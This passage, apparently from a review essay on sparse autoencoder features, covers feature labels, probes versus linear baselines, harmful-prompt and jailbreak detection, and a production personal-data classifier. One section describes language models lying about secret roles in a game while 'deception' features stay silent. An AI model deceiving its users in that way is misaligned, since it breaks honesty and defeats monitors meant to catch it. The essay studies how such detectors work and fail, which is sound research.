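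SAE features probably do better than this, since *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* found that their descriptions scored much higher than those of neurons. But the flaw in the original test also applies to features, and measuring only one kind of error doesn't fix it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested scoring methods on neurons with known concepts, such as those in a classifier's final layer, to see whether correct descriptions would outscore incorrect ones. Recall alone reached 0.67 and precision alone 0.80, where 1 is perfect. *FADE* (2025) uses four measures for the same reason, including one for the feature's effect on the model's output, and found that methods based on a single measure often gave misleading descriptions.

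### Deception features that stay silent

A mismatch matters more when a feature is labeled "deception" and someone hopes to use it to catch a model lying. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had language models play a version of Secret Hitler, a party game in which players hide which team they are on. They gave each model an invented record of the earlier rounds and the role of secret Fascist leader. The other players then demanded to know which team the model was on. All 38 models lied at least once.

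The team checked which features in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, activated during these lies. Features with the automatic descriptions "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not activate in most of the examples. Only one of the features the team expected to see, "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably.

One explanation is that features labeled "deception" respond to the topic of deception rather than to the act of deceiving. A language model writes these labels from passages that activate the feature, and in ordinary text those passages are mostly about lies and betrayal. A player who lies by saying "I am a Liberal" doesn't mention deception, so a feature for the topic should not fire on that sentence. It should fire on an honest newspaper report about fraud. Testing this would require comparing the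 feature's activations on lies and true statements, with and without any mention of deceit. The secrecy feature needs the same check, because the game is about secret roles and the feature might fire just as often when a player tells the truth.

An experiment by DeLeeuw and colleagues fits this explanation. They turned more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B up or down, and the model kept lying about its role, although turning down a feature for bananas stopped it from mentioning bananas. So these features may control what a model talks about without controlling whether it tells the truth.

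The label could also be wrong. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that the situations in earlier tests don't always clearly involve strategic deception, which such a detector is supposed to catch. A model that bluffs in a game that rewards bluffing may be playing its part, in which case a deception feature that doesn't fire hasn't missed anything. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary and ran as few as two games with some models. Their results are a good reason not to trust a feature just because its description says "deception", but they don't show that the models lack a feature that fires when they deceive.

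### Numbers in headlines

Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified headlines from the Obama years with an AUC of 0.782. Its description was "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations or identifiers". The labels are dates, so they are unlikely to be wrong. Numbers were probably more common in one group of headlines than in the other. The AUC doesn't show which group, because a classifier built on one feature can also treat the feature's firing as evidence against the label. For example, the best feature for identifying men among historical figures fired on references to women.

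A correlate can easily reach this level. For a feature that only switches on or off, the AUC is

½ + (r − a)/2

where r and a are the shares of the two groups on which it fires. If 70% of the headlines in one group contained numbers and 14% in the other did (invented figures), a perfect number detector would have an AUC of 0.78 without responding to anything about Obama.

In both the Italy and Obama cases, the feature's description doesn't fit the label. Kantamneni and colleagues blamed the description in the Italy case and the feature in the Obama case. The much higher AUC for Italy makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. Another feature had an AUC of about 0.99 on three news-topic tasks, yet the team concluded that it was responding to the length of the text.

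A better test would measure the feature's AUC separately on headlines without numbers and headlines with numbers. If the feature responds only to the presence of numbers, its AUC should fall to about 0.5 in both groups. If the AUC stays near 0.78, either the description is wrong or the feature responds to something more specific.

Sometimes the data contain no examples that could separate two possible labels for a feature. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a system that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "the" depends on gender. In the system's training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the system choose the masculine "el" could be detecting doctors or men, and every example fits both. The difference matters because a doctor detector would mean that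 the system infers gender from profession, while a detector of men would just be applying Spanish grammar. A sentence about a woman who is a doctor, or a man who isn't, would tell them apart.

### Nearly harmful intent

One forum commenter objected that tests comparing feature probes with linear probes start from a human concept and then look for it in the model. Suppose a benchmark labels prompts for harmful intent, and the model has learned a slightly different concept that correlates at 0.98 with the benchmark's. An SAE that captured the model's concept perfectly would still score lower than a linear probe trained on the benchmark's labels, even though the model's concept is the one that someone trying to understand the model should want.

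The commenter compared this to a general whose foreign troops have a slightly different idea of honour. Understanding their idea helps the general predict what they will do, but it may not help much if the general needs them to behave honourably in the usual sense. Similarly, someone who wants to block harmful prompts needs the benchmark's concept of harmfulness, provided that its labels are good, and has little use for the model's concept.

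When a feature and a label have a correlation of 0.98, very few examples distinguish them. If half of the prompts are harmful and the feature fires on half of them, the feature and the label disagree on only 1%, or 10 prompts in 1,000. A few labelling errors would be enough to hide the difference. Researchers would have to find or write many more prompts on which the feature and the label disagree, then see how the model responds. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request it has partly read, instead of a dataset's labels. If refusals on the disputed prompts match the feature, the model uses a slightly different concept from the one labelled, but if they match the labels, the feature has missed the concept that the model uses.

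The example is hypothetical, and its explanation is a little too convenient, because whenever a feature misses something, its defenders can say that the model has its own version of the concept.

### What makes a firing an error?

Suppose a feature fires on every tiger, every car and nothing else. If it is judged as a tiger detector, every car is a false positive. If its concept is "tiger or car", it has no errors. When a feature's concept is defined as whatever makes it fire, every firing is correct by definition, so calling a firing an error requires a standard that doesn't come from the feature.

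Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for the property of the input that it represents. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. A direction can be right or wrong only once it has a content. Philosophers still disagree about what gives an internal state its content, for example what makes it represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

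Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for activations to represent a property, with an experiment for each. The first is information, which Harding measures as

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations h are known. If a probe predicts Z well, the activations contain information about Z.

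This condition is too weak to settle what counts as an error. The number feature carries information about whether a headline dates from the Obama years, and even an unreliable detector carries some information about its concept. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes the philosopher Fred Dretske's stricter notion of information, under which a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true. If representing something just meant carrying this kind of information, misrepresentation would be impossible.

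Harding's second condition is that the model uses the information. To test this, an experimenter changes the activations so that suitable probes become less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers. If the model then does its task worse, it was using the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) supports this distinction between carrying information and using it with cases from AI and neuroscience. Language models encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require, and many parts of the human visual system carry information about an object's category, but only some of them predict how people categorise it. Huang and colleagues ran a related test on their neurons, using prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They replaced a neuron's activation with its value from another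 prompt and found no evidence that the neurons passed the described concepts on to the output.

The third condition is that the activations can misrepresent the property. Harding's example is the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", which the language model BERT wrongly classifies as ungrammatical. Perhaps BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, an experimenter would change the activation so that the outputs of suitable probes shift towards "noun", again without disturbing other properties. If BERT then gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word. If the activations carried no information about parts of speech, BERT would have no representation to correct.

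This test separates two kinds of miss that look the same in a confusion matrix. The "starts with S" feature did not activate on "short", a clear example of its concept, so it made an error as a classifier. But the model could still spell "short" because it got the letter from a different feature. The model's activation already represented the word correctly, so correcting it would not have improved the output.

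Harding's standard doesn't depend on the feature, since it relies on a true label and on how well the model performs. It therefore has the same problem as CoLA. If the label is wrong, the "correction" moves the activation away from the truth, and if the task's answers are wrong too, the score may even go up.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the third condition because an inaccurate representation can still lead to good performance, and an accurate one to bad performance. A driver who stays on the highways will do fine with a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right, while someone who holds an accurate map upside down will get lost. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also leaves the condition out, because it is redundant for the paper's purposes. Yetman's examples show that a correction that doesn't improve the output is weak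 evidence, because the activation may be wrong in a way that doesn't affect the task, or the rest of the model may misuse it. The examples are less of a problem when a correction improves the output, provided it changed nothing else.

That proviso is hard to meet when two properties are closely correlated. Harding accepts that if no experiment can change one without the other, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent. Harmful intent and the model's near-copy of it could be such a pair. In that case, no experiment could confirm or refute the claim that the model has its own version of the concept. Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability claims should be open to refutation. This claim meets that standard if its defenders say in advance on which inputs the two versions differ and what the model will do with those inputs.

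## Classifiers trained on many features, compared with probes on raw activations

When no single feature matches a label, a feature probe can combine several of them. But anyone with enough labels to train a feature probe could use the same labels to train a linear probe on the model's raw activations, without an SAE. Feature probes therefore need some advantage over linear probes, such as higher accuracy, better results on scarce or unfamiliar data, or decisions that people can inspect.

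### Why a few features might be enough

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, explain why they expected feature probes to cope better with unfamiliar inputs. Their team at Google DeepMind reasoned roughly as follows:

1. An SAE's features correspond to concepts that the model uses.
2. The property to be detected depends on only a few of those concepts.
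3. A classifier limited to a few features has little room to learn spurious correlations, which are cues that go with the label only in the training data.
4. Such a classifier should therefore need fewer examples and keep working when the inputs change.

Researchers call a built-in preference for some rules over others an inductive bias. Here the preference is for rules that use few concepts.

Limiting the probe could reduce the data needed because it leaves fewer possibilities to rule out. Picking one feature from 16,384 takes 14 yes-or-no answers, since 2¹⁴ = 16,384. A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 weights, and with 100 examples many settings of those weights will fit the labels perfectly. In practice, linear probes need much less data than the number of weights suggests, because training usually penalises large weights. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM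 Residual Streams* (2026) fitted a linear direction to 100 examples per class and reached an average AUC of 0.975 across 12 models.

Limiting a probe to a few features also doesn't reliably prevent it from using spurious cues. Suppose a feature for harmful requests predicts 90% of the training labels correctly, because absorption has left gaps in it. If most of the harmless examples happen to be questions, a question-mark feature might predict 95%, and a probe limited to one feature would use that one instead. The limit helps only if the right features are also the best predictors in the training data, and missing or unreliable features make that less likely.

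The assumption that the property depends on few concepts may also be wrong. Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple logical combination of basic concepts such as danger and violence. If it is instead a blend of hundreds of weak signals, a probe on five features will miss most of them. Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on their results, argues that even an SAE with perfect features might not produce probes that generalise much better than linear probes.

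### What the features leave out

An SAE computes its features from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. They usually contain less, because the reconstruction is imperfect. When Smith and colleagues trained probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probes were generally slightly worse.

Using only a few features discards far more information. Eight features that are each on or off can form only 256 patterns, so many different texts will share a pattern, and no classifier, however complex, can use these features to tell them apart. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) measured how often examples with opposite labels share a pattern. In a dataset of tweets labeled sad or not sad, this happened to 95% of the examples with eight features and 0.2% with 128.

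A classifier can lose information without getting worse, though, because a linear probe can't use everything in the activation. Suppose activations have two numbers, and only one of the concepts A, B and C is present at a time. Their directions are (0.71, 0.71), (1, 0) and (0, 1). B and C always have strength 1, while A has strength 0.5 or 1, so A's activation is either (0.35, 0.35) or (0.71, 0.71). The point (0.5, 0.5) lies between these two activations and also halfway between those of B and C. Any straight boundary with both A activations on one side must have that point on the same side, and therefore B or C as well, so no linear probe can detect A without error.

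A TopK SAE with these three directions and k = 1 can select the right feature. On the weaker A, its scores for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.35 and 0.35. On B, they are 0.71, 1 and 0. The right feature has the highest score each time, so a probe on the features can easily classify these inputs.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this matters for real models. In its example, 100 of a million concepts are active at once. Leaving out constant factors, a linear method needs about 20,000 dimensions to recover the active ones, while a nonlinear method that exploits sparsity needs about 920. Many language models have around 4,000 dimensions, which is between the two. A good enough dictionary could therefore support better classifiers than a linear probe, and the experiments below test whether existing SAEs do.

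### Prompts about biological weapons

In their October 2024 note, Bricken and colleagues trained both kinds of probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They trained the probes on synthetic prompts, then tested them on several other synthetic datasets and one they called "human". They used a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, with a million-feature dictionary for Sonnet, and included extra biology text when training the SAEs.

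The team penalised the sum of the absolute weights in the feature probes, which sets most of them to exactly zero. It used the sum of squared weights for the probes on raw activations, which shrinks all the weights without setting any to zero.

On the synthetic prompts, features did as well as raw activations or slightly better, as long as the team took each feature's maximum over the whole prompt. On the human dataset, reading only the last token worked better than taking maxima, and for Sonnet the raw activations slightly outperformed the features. Bricken and colleagues suggest that maximum pooling may have led the probe to overfit the synthetic data, since it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt. The synthetic data also contained spurious cues. The human dataset is probably the more relevant test for a classifier meant to screen real users' requests.

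The features did best on a dataset translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into encodings such as base64. The feature probe had an AUC of 0.96 and the raw-activation probe 0.90, a larger gap than on the same dataset before translation. In one example, putting a question about the long-term effects of pneumonia into text-message spelling changed the raw-activation probe's classification, while the feature probe still classified the question as harmless.

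This is evidence that features can still work when the data's format changes, but it comes from one subject area and from an SAE trained on a mix heavy in biology data. The baseline may also have been weak, because Bricken and colleagues pooled raw activations by taking the maximum of each coordinate, a method that Kantamneni and colleagues later found works poorly.

They also trained decision trees, which apply a series of tests to one number at a time, such as whether a feature is above a cut-off. The trees were less accurate than logistic regression, but trees on features beat trees on raw activations. This is expected, because a single feature often means something, unlike most single coordinates of an activation. A small tree is also easy to read. One simplified example used just three features, the first of which fired on mentions of dangerous pathogens.

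### The surprising strength of the residual

The residual, x − x̂, is the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on the residual and gave its predictions to the feature probe as an extra input. Where features had done worse than raw activations, this closed the gap. A classifier that used only the residual also did about as well as one that used the features or the raw activations, which is surprising because the residual should have been useless if the SAE had captured everything relevant to the label.

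They didn't investigate further, but they suggest that the cause could be shrinkage, a side effect of the L1 penalty. Suppose that one concept is present with strength s along a direction of length 1, and the SAE gives its feature strength a. The loss is

(s − a)² + λa

which is lowest at a = s − λ/2. The SAE therefore underestimates the strength by λ/2, and the residual contains a small copy of the feature's direction with that strength. If λ = 0.4 and s = 3, the feature fires at 2.8 and the residual keeps 0.2. A classifier can learn to read this remnant even though it is small.

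If shrinkage fully explains why the residual is informative, the residual should be much less informative for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which don't penalise the strength of feature activations. If it stays informative, those SAEs are missing something that matters for the label. Either way, a feature probe can perform well even when the residual also contains information about the label.

### A test on 113 datasets

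Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels to test whether feature probes help in general, rather than on a single subject. The tasks included predicting whether a news headline appeared on the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, and whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran the main experiments on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

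They asked whether adding feature probes would help someone who already has good tools. The existing tools were five classifiers trained on raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on a few principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. Then they added feature probes to the choices and repeated the procedure. They call this the "quiver of arrows" approach.

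Choosing the probe on validation data prevents a common mistake, which is to train probes on dozens of SAEs and report the one with the best test score. That score is high partly by luck. When the choice is made on validation data, an extra option can make the result worse. Suppose a feature probe has a true AUC of 0.89 and the best alternative has 0.90 (invented figures). The feature probe will sometimes do better on the validation data by chance, and choosing it will lower the test score.

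With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the rule chose a feature probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues weren't surprised, because an inductive bias matters least when data are plentiful. They therefore made the tasks harder in three ways:

- They cut the number of training examples, to as few as two.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
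- They flipped up to half of the training labels at random.

They used the same rule for scarce data and unbalanced classes. Flipped labels make the validation data unreliable too, so in that condition they compared logistic regression directly with one feature probe. Feature probes gave no meaningful improvement at any setting in any of the three conditions. The rule chose feature probes for as many as 40 datasets, so they were often competitive, but having them available didn't raise the average.

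These are averages over very different tasks, and they don't rule out an advantage on particular ones. They also come mainly from layer 20, which Kantamneni and colleagues used because the baselines did best there. A concept that has a clean feature in layer 12 might be spread over many features by layer 20. This would hurt a probe limited to a few features more than a linear probe, which can combine many weak signals.

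### The living-room feature in French

To check the claim about unfamiliar inputs, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on eight datasets and tested them on altered versions. They translated some of the texts, replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and used harder examples of grammar and logical entailment. Logistic regression on raw activations generally held up better than the feature probe.

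The feature probe had likely either relied on spurious features or used the right features, which then no longer fired on the altered data. To separate these explanations, the team took the eight main features for each of three tasks and had a language model rank them by how relevant their descriptions were. Removing the less relevant features raised the AUC on the altered data by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another, while the third task seemed to need all eight. Spurious features were therefore part of the problem, but the gains from removing them were much smaller than the drop in performance.

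The clearest case was detecting the phrase "living room". One feature, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French. The team then translated the phrase into 15 languages. The feature was more active on the English version than on any other and didn't fire on the French one.

This feature passes almost every test someone would think to apply. Its description is right, it isn't spurious, and it classifies the training distribution almost perfectly. But it detects a narrower concept than the label covers. Limiting a probe to a few features makes this problem worse, because the probe has no other features that can compensate when its main one stops firing.

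Bricken and colleagues found the opposite pattern with translated prompts, but their probe used many features from anywhere in a long prompt. If one feature responded only to English, others could make up for it. The two studies also used different models and dictionaries, so their results don't show which of these differences mattered.

### How a stronger baseline changed the result

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain why their results were less favourable than the October 2024 note. Their main experiments read only the last token, whereas the note's best results took the maximum over the prompt. On a random sample of their datasets, they compared three arrangements:

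| What the feature probe reads | What the baselines read | Datasets on which the feature probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum | Last token or attention pooling | 8.7% |

Pooling made feature probes look much better only when the baselines were limited to one token. When the baselines also used attention pooling, the feature probes lost more than half of their wins. The percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 datasets out of 46, although the paper describes a sample of 60. With so few wins, a handful of datasets could change the percentages noticeably.

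Pooled features beat even the stronger baseline on some datasets. But the middle row compares a classifier that uses the whole text with one that uses a single token, so it doesn't separate the benefit of features from the benefit of using more text.

### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues tested the inductive-bias argument more directly by choosing a task on which they expected features to have an advantage. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some prompts included jailbreaks, wordings meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The test used types of jailbreak that did not appear in training. Other prompts placed harmful text inside a harmless task, such as counting its words, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting alarming language.

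A linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single feature from Google's public SAEs was clearly worse. The team had trained these SAEs on ordinary text formatted as user messages, without the model's own replies, and suspected that they were missing features specific to conversations. It therefore trained them further on real chat data.

The extra training helped considerably, bringing the best single feature's performance closer to the linear probe's, though still below it. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the SAE's training data made no measurable difference, so the SAE seems to have lacked chat data in general rather than these particular prompts.

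Combining features closed most of the remaining gap. With five or more, the feature probes were nearly perfect on familiar data and close to the linear probe on unfamiliar data. But they lost more accuracy than the linear probe when the data changed. According to the argument, a probe with a handful of features should have generalised better than the linear probe, which has thousands of weights.

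Smith and colleagues offer two main kinds of explanation. The model may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept, in which case the linear probe succeeds by mixing many concepts that an SAE correctly keeps apart. Or the model may represent the concept, but the SAE learned it badly. Chat data helped, which suggests that the SAE was at least part of the problem. The team had also used features to find and remove formatting differences between its harmful and harmless data, which would have helped the linear probe too.

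Linear probes do not always achieve such near-perfect scores. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained detectors of malicious prompts on all but one of a group of datasets and tested them on the one left out. Its main linear probe averaged about 82% but scored only 43% on one dataset. Feature-based classifiers also learned shortcuts specific to particular datasets. Both kinds of probe can fail badly on new data, and it is hard to predict which data will cause failures.

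Probes with similar AUCs can also differ widely in how many harmful prompts they catch when false positives must be rare. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, the direction with an average AUC of 0.975 caught 71% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. A second method had an AUC of 0.962 but caught only 61%.

### Using every feature at once

Gallifant and colleagues report much better results for features. They used the public SAEs for three Gemma 2 models and classified texts for properties such as toxicity and attempted jailbreaks. They kept the whole dictionary instead of choosing a few features, reduced each feature to a one or a zero for the whole text, and trained logistic regression on the result. These classifiers usually beat both a linear probe on the last token and a classifier based on word counts, with F1 scores above 0.8.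 Features from the middle layers tended to do best.

On a toxicity dataset in five languages, their features scored between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the linear probe and 0.75 to 0.80 for a small selection of features. The ranking held with less training data. Training on English and testing on other languages lowered F1 by 15–20%, a substantial loss but smaller than that of the French living-room feature, which failed almost completely. Translating the texts into English first didn't work better.

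The advantage was less consistent across languages. Across all transfers between languages, the full set of features reached the highest scores but varied widely, and the small selections had a better average. Someone who needs a dependable classifier for several languages might prefer a small selection.

In another experiment, Gallifant and colleagues used features from Gemma 2's 2-billion-parameter model to predict whether the 9-billion-parameter chat model would answer a question correctly. These features predicted this about as well as the larger model's own features, and better than last-token activations. F1 was above 0.8 when the prompt included the correct background text, but fell by about 20% when the team removed or swapped that text.

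*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns against explaining the disagreement with Kantamneni and colleagues by pooling alone. The features were pooled over the whole text, while the linear probe used only the last token, but the two studies also differ in their tasks, feature selection and classifiers. No experiment has isolated the effect of each difference. Kantamneni and colleagues did test one factor, turning feature strengths into ones and zeros, and found that it made no significant difference on their datasets.

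A classifier that uses the whole dictionary doesn't test the inductive-bias argument, which depends on using few concepts. With 16,000 or more inputs, the classifier has more weights to fit than a linear probe on raw activations, so any advantage has to come from the nonlinearity or the pooling.

### Image features under distribution shift

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes, once from an image model's usual output and once from SAE features. They then tested the classifiers on four unfamiliar versions of the same classes. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from using SAE features instead of the usual output.

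| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | +0.61 | +2.18 | −1.86 |
| New photographs | +0.46 | +2.38 | −2.23 |
| Sketches | +1.20 | +0.33 | −3.38 |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | +3.64 | −2.51 | −2.39 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other art | −8.84 | −1.77 | −4.13 |

Features beat raw activations in only 5 of the 12 comparisons on unfamiliar images, although Olson and colleagues conclude that features improve generalisation. Averaged over the four unfamiliar sets, features lowered accuracy for all three models. The changes for DINOv2 are large enough to be interesting, with accuracy rising from 58.19% to 61.83% on difficult photographs and falling from 75.15% to 66.31% on art. The fall on art may have occurred because the team trained the SAEs only on ImageNet, where paintings and cartoons are uncommon, but the team didn't test this.

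When the team trained SAEs without a sparsity penalty, classifiers on the SAE features did about as well as those on the original output. Some of the gains therefore seem to come from sparsity, not just from having eight times as many inputs. However, the team used the same training settings for all its linear classifiers and notes that more tuning might improve the baselines.

### Finding personal data in messages to a shopping company

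The strongest case for using feature probes in practice comes from *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company with a large online shopping business, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. Goodfire couldn't train on customers' messages for privacy reasons, so it trained the classifier on machine-written messages and hoped it would work on real ones.

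Goodfire ran the messages through Llama 3.1 8B and trained classifiers to label each token. On real messages in English and Japanese, the feature probe found more of the personal data than the probe on raw activations, and its performance fell much less from machine-written to real text. It also beat probes with attention pooling, which Goodfire had tuned extensively. Rakuten deployed the feature probe.

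DeBERTa, a smaller language model whose weights were fine-tuned for the task, did as well as the feature probe at marking the exact boundaries of personal data, and better when partial matches counted. Goodfire argues that probes are easier to extend, because one run of Llama can serve many of them and adding a new one doesn't affect the others. This advantage applies to probes in general, including linear ones.

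The choice of classifier may have helped the features. Goodfire tried logistic regression and two tree-based methods on each kind of input and kept the best, which was tree-based in both cases. Trees split the data one coordinate at a time, which may put raw activations at a disadvantage, and the decision trees in the biological-weapons study also did better with features. But the attention probes don't split the data this way, and they also did worse than the features.

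Goodfire was surprised by the result and suggests several reasons why it differs from earlier work. The change from machine-written to real messages may have been larger than the changes in other studies. Its relatively small dictionary of 32,768 features may have reduced feature splitting. The task was to label tokens, not whole prompts, and much of the text was Japanese, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support. The language may have mattered, because the feature probe did not beat the raw-activation probe on English-only data from the training distribution. But when Goodfire deliberately mislabelled some of the training data, features generally did better even in English.

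The company has a commercial interest in showing that its methods work, and outsiders can't repeat the main test because the customer messages are private. Even so, the test used real data and several serious baselines, and the reported results include cases where the features lost. It is good evidence that feature probes can win on a particular task, but only weak evidence of how often they will.

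### Four features from anywhere in the model

Studies from 2026 have looked more closely at which tasks suit features. Spanioli and David built classifiers for 24 of the 113 datasets from simple logical rules, such as "feature A or feature B fires, and feature C does not". The rules used 3.8 features on average and could draw on all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B. They could test whether a feature fired at the end of the text, anywhere in it, or at least twice.

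| Classifier | Where it looks | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe on raw activations | Layer 20, last token | 83.84% |
| Probe with access to 16,384 features | Layer 20, last token | 81.66% |
| Rule with about four features | All layers and tokens | 80.49% |
| Rule with a few features | Layer 20, last token | 74.02% |

Rules using four well-chosen features came within about one percentage point of a probe that could use a whole dictionary, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the rules could use features from anywhere in the model, while the other probes were limited to one layer and token. Spanioli and David found that the rules fell 7.64 points behind under the same limit. Only 2.7% of the features in the rules came from layer 20, which supports the worry that testing features at one layer understates their performance. No linear probe in this comparison had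 access to every layer and token, so the results don't show that features would match raw activations on equal terms.

Restricting the classifier to logical rules barely lowered its score. Logistic regression, boosted trees and a small neural network using the same few features all scored between 80.39% and 80.61%, so the limit was the information in those features.

The type of task made a bigger difference. On 13 tasks where the label depends on what the text contains, such as spam, sentiment and clickbait, the rules beat the full feature probe by an average of 2.57 percentage points. One rule for sorting support tickets between IT and human resources used only two features and beat the probe by 10.67 points. On 11 tasks about relations between sentences or ideas, such as paraphrase, logical entailment and question answering, the rules were 5.58 points behind. This fits the inductive-bias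 argument, which assumes that the target depends on few concepts. That assumption is reasonable for spam, but a short list of topics isn't enough to tell whether one sentence follows from another.

How many features a task needs can also vary in a less obvious way. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) predicted when GPT-2 Small would choose the wrong one of two names to complete a sentence:

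| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 feature | 0.839 |
| 10 features | 0.837 |
| 20 features | 0.872 |
| 50 features | 0.920 |
| 100 features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| Raw activation, 768 numbers | 0.929 |

The best feature accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and adding the next nine did not improve it. The classifier needed about 100 features to match the probe on raw activations. Someone who stopped at ten would have concluded that adding more features from the dictionary would not help.

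### Newer dictionaries and newer models

Better SAEs might eventually produce better probes, but progress has been slow. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend that wasn't statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a newer design that beats earlier ones on the classification tasks in *SAEBench*, but only marginally on the 113 datasets. Gains on a smaller benchmark may therefore not carry over to a more varied one.

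Barin-Pacela and colleagues looked for the cause using synthetic data with known concepts. They trained probes on some combinations of concepts and tested them on combinations that never occurred in training. When they used the true concept directions and searched for the best strengths on each input, accuracy on the new combinations was about 97%, so the task was solvable. Linear probes failed on many new combinations because they had learned to rely on concepts that happened to occur together. SAE features gave no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

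Keeping the SAE's dictionary but replacing its encoder with a slower search didn't help, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the problem to the dictionary's directions. A dictionary learned with the slower search from the start did much better. With up to 500 concepts, it reached 92% on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. But with thousands of concepts, it also failed to learn the right directions and did worse than the linear probe.

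They then tried the same methods on eight text datasets with two real language models:

| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| Probe on SAE features | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Probe on features from the slower method | 92.38% | 95.79% |

The slower method scored highest on both models, but it beat the linear probe by less than 0.2 percentage points. These tests also used familiar data, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in ordinary text. The large advantage on new combinations has so far appeared only in synthetic data.

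Results on newer and larger language models look similar. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) used Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B to predict whether an AI agent needed to call an external tool, such as a database, at its next step. Feature probes were right 71.4% of the time for Gemma and 75.3% for GPT-OSS, on data where guessing scores about 50%. Probes on raw activations did better for both models. On a different benchmark, with no retraining, neither kind of probe was consistently better.

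Tatsat and Shater, of the bank Barclays, still prefer feature probes because an auditor can see which features contributed to a warning. Their results show that this benefit depends heavily on the task. For judging how risky a tool call was, Gemma's top features responded to passwords, logins and authentication, which makes sense. The top features for judging whether a tool was needed responded to numbers, punctuation and common words, and Gemma's probe used 2,000 features. Switching off the 200 most important ones changed only one of ten test decisions, so an auditor could read all their descriptions and still not know why the probe had raised an alarm.

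## Using features to inspect datasets and find new patterns

The tests of feature probes all started with a concept that someone had already named and labelled, such as spam or harmful intent. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that nobody had listed. For example, an SAE might be used to find out what popular headlines have in common, rather than to check whether a text mentions dogs.

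A new pattern in a dataset may involve a familiar concept. A researcher may not know, for example, that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks. A linear probe trained to predict clicks could be accurate without revealing this, because its weights don't correspond to a list of concepts. A dictionary of features provides such a list, which the researcher can search for features that correlate with clicks.

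Peng and colleagues point out that the best-known negative results, from Kantamneni and colleagues and from *AxBench*, come from tasks with known concepts. They don't rule out SAEs being useful for those tasks too. They also accept that someone could agree with the distinction and still see little reason to work on SAEs, if they think the most important problems involve known concepts.

### Why misses do less harm in discovery

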